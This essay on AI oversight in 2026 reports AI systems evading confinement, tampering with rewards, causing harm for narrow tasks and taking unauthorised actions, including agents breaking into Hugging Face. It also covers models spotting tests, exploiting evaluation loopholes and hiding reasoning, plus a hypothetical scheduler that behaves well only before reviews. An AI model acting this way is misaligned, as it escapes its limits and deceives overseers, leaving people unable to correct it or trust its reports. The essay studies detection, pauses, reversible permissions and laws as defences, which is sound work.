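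Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed, though some environments still awaited human review. Anthropic never announced a general stop. In mid-August it had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

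Anthropic has some evidence that repairs work. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of the flawed environments that its checks had caught, and in simulations that model broke out of its confinement and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available Claude models it tested in the same simulations behaved nearly as badly. If repairs do work, a developer can find a fault, remove much of its cause and reasonably carry on, which isn't the reckless persistence that Kendiukhov describes. But Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

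### Faults the companies already knew about

Anthropic blamed the July incidents on two habits of its models. Claude had interpreted evidence to suit its belief that the systems it was attacking weren't real, and it had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both habits in documents it published with earlier models, so it had released and relied on models with known faults of the kind that later contributed to the incidents. In a later assessment, it added that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Because Anthropic knew what kind of fault to expect but not how severe it was, its decision was partly open and partly unexamined delegation.

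GPT-5.6 Sol also stayed on sale after OpenAI published the 56% figure. OpenAI plans to retire it from ChatGPT on 23 December, but only because it generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes users dismayed to lose it, including one who said it was the only model usable for cybersecurity research.

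Customers used Sol with safeguards, however, and OpenAI believes these would have prevented the break-in. If so, the break-in wasn't a decisive reason to withdraw the model. Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic kept giving selected partners access to it without its cyber safeguards and was still drafting rules for them at the end of August. Neither company's account of its response mentions withdrawing a model that customers were already using.

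### Reasons to keep going

Companies had less reason to pause development if they expected to fall behind competitors. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this rule, a company in a close race keeps going even when its safeguards are inadequate, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicted of rivals with similar capabilities. Anthropic still paused some of its training a few months later, at its own discretion.

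When OpenAI explained its pause in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance. He wanted to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The US government didn't encourage a longer pause either. In late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Earlier in the year the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of Claude. That is closer to Kendiukhov's scenario, in which officials tell a company to switch off its safeguards.

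### Attempts at a common brake

A company that fears its rivals would find it easier to stop if they had to stop too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, warn the others and wait for them to pause too. In 2026, OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic paused work because of what it found. No agreement required it to pause, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

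In July, 1,171 employees of several companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated research might push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

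The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz has long stressed this distinction. He wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that until the Hugging Face break-in he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing so were poor, though he would already have wanted them to spend more on safety.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it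 risks little more than embarrassment.

Two months later the same people asked again. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo a few hours afterwards. By then there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, to place outside evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block training or releases. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successor, which would limit how much research they could delegate to their newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If the waiting period had started on the day of release, GPT-6 Astra could have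 helped develop its successor for at most the last 15 days, apart from limited exceptions for safety work.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, which the industry would raise as companies proved their safeguards. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. But the scheme needs a way to measure how smart a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that OpenAI also didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. If companies can't see whether their rivals are complying, they are back in the war of attrition that *Racing to Ruin*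 describes.

A slowdown faces other obstacles. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford to follow rules that start-ups can't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. An agreement among competitors might also count as a cartel, a problem Critch foresaw for his company boards, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

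Critics also disagree about what the companies would do with the extra time. In late November some accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning that it plans to hand power over to AI. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), thinks the company has no plan. If he is right, people at Anthropic could hand over authority without ever deciding to.

### How long the restraint lasted and what it cost

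The main measures that the companies announced, in rough order, were:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks after the July break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks after the July incidents, longer for some |
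| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The update to Astra | Nearly two months, until 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next main model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and each ended when the company decided that its own repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

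OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This alignment tax is far above the 2% that Kendiukhov thought companies might refuse to accept. It applies to only some of OpenAI's work, but the company accepted it within weeks of the break-in.

The pauses themselves probably set OpenAI back less. Its models have been gaining about 16 points a year on its capabilities index, so even if its two pauses in training, 25 days altogether, had stopped all progress, it would have lost about one point. The actual loss may have been larger because some work waited longer for new security, or smaller because much of the research continued.

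OpenAI fell behind for a time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the old Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The new Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Google's 60 but behind Anthropic's 65. Anthropic still led after pausing some of its own training over the summer, so restraint alone probably doesn't explain OpenAI's position.

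Investors didn't obviously punish either company. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, although it had put off its public listing until 2027. Anthropic had been listed for 11 days when Amodei announced the delay to its next model, and its shares rose 16% that day. A broker had also recommended the shares and an important stock index had added them, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the delay.

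Hobbhahn was wrong to expect no voluntary pauses, and Kendiukhov's description of people who ignore every warning doesn't fit these two companies. A near miss did make them more careful. But they used the pauses to repair their systems and then delegated again, to more capable models, which is closer to what Shlegeris feared. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the repairs worked. The public record may also leave out cases in which a company found a fault and carried on. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company.

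Amodei said no safety incident had caused Anthropic's latest delay. The company had decided to require better safeguards and alignment before training its next generation of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic will then have to weigh that promise against whatever its rivals have released.

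## Safety priorities if no lie is needed

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic caught their own models misbehaving, stopped some work for days or weeks, and then gave newer models more to do. Much AI safety research rests on the hope that discoveries like these will make people hold back. If people hand over authority even when no AI deceives them, this research can still help, but people will also need other protections.

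### Finding hidden goals

Detection-focused safety work uses research and testing to reveal hidden goals or deception before or during a system's use. Some researchers give a system chances to misbehave when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Others study its internal activity for patterns linked to deception, as OpenBrain's safety team does in *AI 2027*. Researchers also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, looking for plans that the answer leaves out.

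Each method can miss things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions.

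Finding a fault in a model protects people only if somebody acts on it. The developer might retrain the model, delay its release or limit what customers can do with it. A buyer might choose another product, and a government might forbid some uses. Other companies might check their own models for the same fault, as Anthropic did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What a finding is worth

Suppose that an organisation is about to give authority to a misaligned system. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the misalignment, and *q* the chance that people who learn of it then withhold the authority. Detection prevents the handover only if both things happen, so the share of the risk that remains is

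1 − *d* × *q*

The values in this table are illustrative:

| | People withhold authority 20% of the time (*q* = 0.2) | People withhold authority 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests catch half of all cases (*d* = 0.5)** | 0.90 remains | 0.55 remains |
| **Tests catch nine cases in ten (*d* = 0.9)** | 0.82 remains | 0.19 remains |

Much better tests remove most of the risk if people usually act on the results, but very little if they usually don't. When *d* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, raising *d* by 0.1 removes two percentage points of the risk, while raising *q* by 0.1 removes five. If equal increases in *d* and *q* cost the same, the money should go to whichever is lower.

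In open delegation, people already have the evidence, so *d* is 1 and the share of risk that remains is 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.2, 80% of the risk remains and no test can reduce it. In unexamined delegation, *d* is low because nobody looks, so an ordinary audit could raise it without any research into deception. Only concealed delegation needs the specialised methods.

The two chances also affect each other. Clear proof persuades more people than an odd test result. If better methods raise *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 and also make the evidence convincing enough to raise *q* from 0.2 to 0.5, the share of the risk that remains falls from 90% to 55%. False alarms lower *q* because they make it easier to dismiss a genuine warning, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. If a more sensitive test raised *d* to 0.9 but produced so many false alarms that *q* fell to 0.1, 91% of the risk would remain, up from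 90%.

### Why detection still matters

People often delegate to a system because they trust it, so evidence that it is untrustworthy removes their reason to delegate. The bank that tests a trading system for six months would surely not use it after learning that it planned to ignore the risk limits, because the bank would lose its own money. *q* is probably high wherever the people who decide also bear the harm.

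Evidence can also move governments, as Carl Shulman argued when he imagined honest AI advisers warning the leaders of the great powers. Governments commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to understand the risks well enough to respond in proportion. Companies have responded to test results too. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. But these tests covered dangerous abilities, not hidden goals, and the companies still released the models.

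Finally, an AI system may lie to people even if they would delegate to it without being lied to. A system that hides its goals could also defeat most other protections. For example, if a company reviews its AI scheduler's authority every year, a deceptive scheduler would behave well before each review. Detecting deception therefore helps the other measures work.

### Why detection is not enough

A misaligned AI system may have no hidden goal. The firm that told its purchasing system to keep recorded costs down can read that instruction at any time, and a test for hidden goals would correctly find none. The directors might even take this result as a reason to give the system more authority, although the test did not check whether low recorded costs are good for the business.

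The fault may also lie in an institution, and testing its AI systems one at a time would not reveal it. Sahoo describes institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, which is sensible from their own point of view. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armies, where human control might shrink in steps too small for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority. It suggests following the same institutions over years and forecasting trends, which would detect changes in institutions rather than faults in individual AI systems.

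Rivals may also ignore a finding. If an audit leads one haulage company to drop a scheduler that overworks drivers, its contracts may go to rivals that still use it, leaving just as many drivers overworked.

### Measures that do not depend on catching a lie

The main alternatives address different parts of the problem:

| Measure | What it changes | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
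| Detection | The chance of finding a fault | Concealed delegation | There may be no secret, or no response |
| A lower alignment tax | How often people use misaligned systems | Open delegation | People still need time to check |
| Rules decided in advance | The chance that a finding stops something | Open delegation | Whoever wrote the rule can change it |
| Limited, reversible permissions | How much damage a mistake does | All three kinds | Renewal can become a formality |
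| Keeping people skilled | Whether anyone can notice a fault or take over | Unexamined delegation | It looks wasteful while the system works |
| Agreements among rivals | The pressure to ignore a finding | Open delegation | Rivals can't easily verify compliance |
| Law | The least checking that anyone may do | Unexamined delegation | People can comply on paper only |

### Lowering the alignment tax

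The formula above gives the share of existing risk that remains after detection. Alignment research can reduce the risk before any testing. If *d* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, halving the number of misaligned systems would leave 0.45 of the original risk, while raising *d* to 0.9 instead would leave 0.82.

Research that makes aligned systems easier to use also changes what competitors choose. In the earlier game with two firms, each gained 4 by dropping its alignment meetings. Suppose the AI then makes worse decisions that reduce the firm's own payoff by 1, leaving a net gain of 3. If better methods let the directors check the AI in a fifth of the time, dropping the meetings would gain only 0.8, less than the 1 lost to worse decisions. Both boards would then keep the meetings without an agreement or law.

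The evidence that companies will pay something for safety is encouraging but limited. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Buyers must also be able to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned, so this remedy depends partly on detecting misalignment.

Research can't remove all the delay that oversight causes, because people take time to check things. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes this as a structural limit: the more of a process an organisation automates, the less a supervisor can monitor without defeating the purpose of automating it. An aligned purchasing system that waits for a buyer to approve each order is little faster than the buyer. The firm saves time by letting the system act alone, but it then needs another way to check whether the system should still be trusted to do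 so.

### Deciding beforehand what a finding will stop

People who discover a fault in a system they already rely on have many reasons to excuse it, but they can decide in advance how they will respond. In what policymakers call an if-then commitment, a company commits to taking a certain step if a test finds a certain result. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists these commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures, along with evaluations and thresholds for dangerous abilities.

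In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve. These plans sometimes work, as when OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August 2026 because its framework required it to. Most remain voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into law. A company can easily drop a promise that only it enforces, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

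If no lie is needed, a rule that requires proof of deception may never apply, but rules could use other conditions. For example, a city that lets an AI system allocate its road repair budget could set a rule for when complaints fall but a yearly inspection finds as many potholes as before. The system could then only make suggestions until somebody had explained the difference. A company could set a minimum share of decisions that a person must review, and a maximum time that its staff would need to take over the work. The indicators of lost influence that Kulveit and colleagues proposed could also serve as conditions.

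Someone who doesn't gain from the system needs to enforce such a rule. If the manager whose bonus depends on falling complaints also commissions the inspection, the city will probably never find a mismatch between the complaint numbers and the inspection results.

### Permissions that people can take back

An organisation can also limit how much it could lose. The road repair system might control only small repairs, or a tenth of the budget, until the city has compared its results with those of human engineers. The council could also let the system's authority expire every year. At present, someone who doubts a system usually has to persuade the organisation to act against it. With an expiry date, those who want to keep the system have to make the case for renewing its authority, which ends if nobody acts.

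The city would also need a realistic alternative when the permission expires. Sienicki and Sienicki note that preparations for recovery have to begin before anything fails. This could mean keeping some engineers, owning the data the system uses, and having a second supplier that could take over. The Pentagon found with Claude that removing a system takes much longer than ordering its removal.

A company might not prepare to reverse its decision to hand work to an AI. In an invented example, a haulage company adopts an AI scheduler and dismisses its dispatchers. It later finds that the scheduler's accidents will cost 15 million over the next five years. Rebuilding the dispatch office would cost 20 million, so the directors keep the scheduler. Keeping a few dispatchers would have cost 5 million by then, but the company could have gone back to human dispatch for 6 million and would have done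 so.

The dispatchers cost the company 5 million whether or not the scheduler fails, and they save it 9 million if it does. Keeping them is a good investment for the company only if the chance of failure is above 56%. If the accidents would also cost other road users 30 million, keeping the dispatchers is worthwhile overall when that chance is above 13%. At 30%, a company that considers only its own accounts would dismiss them, and the public would be worse off. This is an argument for laws that require companies to keep some way of returning to human control, at least where a failure would mostly hurt others.

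After several good years, the council may renew the system's authority after only a minute's discussion at the end of a long meeting. Requiring the council to hear from an engineer who opposes the renewal might help, but the city would still need to employ such an engineer.

### Keeping people able to do the work

People can take work back from an AI only if they still understand it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps without direction, and argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires.

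Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of several ways human oversight of AI weakens. When an agent keeps asking its user for permission, the user stops reading the requests. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. People who learn a subject with AI may never gain the knowledge to supervise it. They also fear that training could make the problem worse. Companies train models on people's reactions, so if tired users approve poor work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

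They recommend that developers make agents pause at important moments and help users catch up on what the agents have done. Employers should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate people out of supervision, and make sure they keep practising the underlying work.

Too many approval requests can weaken oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also favours some deliberate friction, but warns that supervisors who receive requests too often may begin to approve them by habit. A supervisor who receives 240 requests in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If the agent asks about only the 12 most serious decisions, they have 40 minutes for each. The organisation then has to choose well which decisions are serious, because nobody will review the other 228.

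The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for these remedies. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on decades of research into automation, but it presents its remedies as a list of proposals. The need for practice may also vary by job, since the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies reached different results on how much skill doctors lose within months. Practice is also expensive, and it will look most wasteful when the system is most reliable, which is when people are losing the most skill.

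### Agreements among rivals

The formula for remaining risk treats the decision to withhold authority as a single choice, so it can greatly underestimate the risk when several rivals each decide. Suppose that five companies could each deploy the same misaligned system, that one deployment is enough to cause the harm, and that each company would hold back 90% of the time after hearing of the fault. If they decide independently, all five hold back only 59% of the time. With *d* at 0.9, 47% of the risk remains, compared with 19% with one company.

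In practice, each company is more likely to hold back if the others do, so an agreement can make restraint much easier, as a market-wide trading halt does for traders. No such agreement governed the pauses of 2026.

Rivals also need to agree on something they can observe. A company can see when a competitor releases a model, so a waiting period between releases would be fairly easy to check, but it can't see whether the competitor's engineers read code carefully or approve it at a glance. Agreements may therefore be better at limiting the speed of AI development than at preserving human judgement. Anthropic, for example, could respect a waiting period while letting Claude review all of its code.

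### Legal duties of human oversight

A law can require every competitor to keep some checks, so that none gains an advantage by dropping them. The best-developed example is the European Union's AI Act. Its oversight rule, quoted in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use.

The person in charge of such a system must be able to:

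- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it, for example with a button that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

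None of these duties depends on proof that a system lied, so they are well suited to cases where people delegate authority without scrutiny. But the right to stop a system guarantees only nominal control, and Article 14 doesn't require organisations to be able to operate without the system.

It also puts most of the responsibility on the company that supplies the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that this focus neglects the design and working conditions that lead people to rely on AI too much, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. An overseer with two minutes for each case may understand automation bias and still approve everything.

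The rule covers particular uses, such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice. A system that chose a firm's suppliers would probably fall outside it unless the firm also let the system decide whom to hire. Much of what the automated companies in Critch's story do would therefore be unregulated.

The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments published that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The EU postponed them because technical standards and official guidance were late and the European Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. The amendments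 also weakened a duty to train staff, so companies now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they understand it well enough.

California has a narrower law, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

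National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A human reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee is on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the result. The system hasn't lied and a test for hidden goals would have found nothing, but checking the file was enough to catch the problem.

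The law helps employees challenge careless reviews. They must receive notice that a system was the main basis for the decision, and can ask for a description of their data that it used. In a case about a missing review, once the other side shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

However, the reviewer may use the same data that misled the system, and the law doesn't specify how long a review should take. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a careful review costs an employer $140 in staff time and skipping it has a 10% chance of leading to the penalty, skipping it costs $50 on average. A lawsuit by a public prosecutor could cost far more, because the law also allows claims for punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent depends on whether officials bring cases.

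Lawmakers narrowed the rules to get them passed. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even the most innocuous tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill also covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers themselves sue, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

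The law exempts some uses required by federal defence and national security contracts, although competitive pressure to delegate may be strongest in that field. Unions can also agree to waive the law if their contract protects workers from management by algorithm. Employers in other states don't have to carry out the short review that the law requires, so a company could move its staff out of California. But few companies are likely to move for that reason, and a modest rule might do more good than a strict one because companies would be more likely to obey it.

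### What researchers recommend

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Reversible measures ease this dilemma. A permission that expires each year, or a law that legislators must renew, does less harm if the fear behind it turns out to be wrong.

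Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes a sceptical view, finding such scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence. Its main argument is that regulators with limited staff could neglect more immediate and measurable harms. It still recommends further research and better measurement, and describes its result as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. It also recommends that regulators treat misuse by people separately from risks that arise within AI systems. Authority that people give away doesn't fit neatly into either category, so a regulator that used only those two could overlook it.

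South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, alongside evaluating AI systems and studying their wider effects. It counts control that people passively give up as loss of control, so a programme that followed it would have to study organisations as well as models.

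Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of human supervisors as seriously as the abilities of their agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends research on how armies can best use human judgement where it is still better than AI's. Christiano and Shulman would put more effort into alignment, and Critch would put more into bargaining and governance among those who use it.

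These researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is and which work matters most, but better measurement would help all of them. Auditors could begin by measuring how often people change an AI system's decisions and how long an organisation would need before it could work without the system. The results would help regulators move on to other harms if the sceptics are right, and otherwise an organisation would learn that it was losing control while it could still take the work back.
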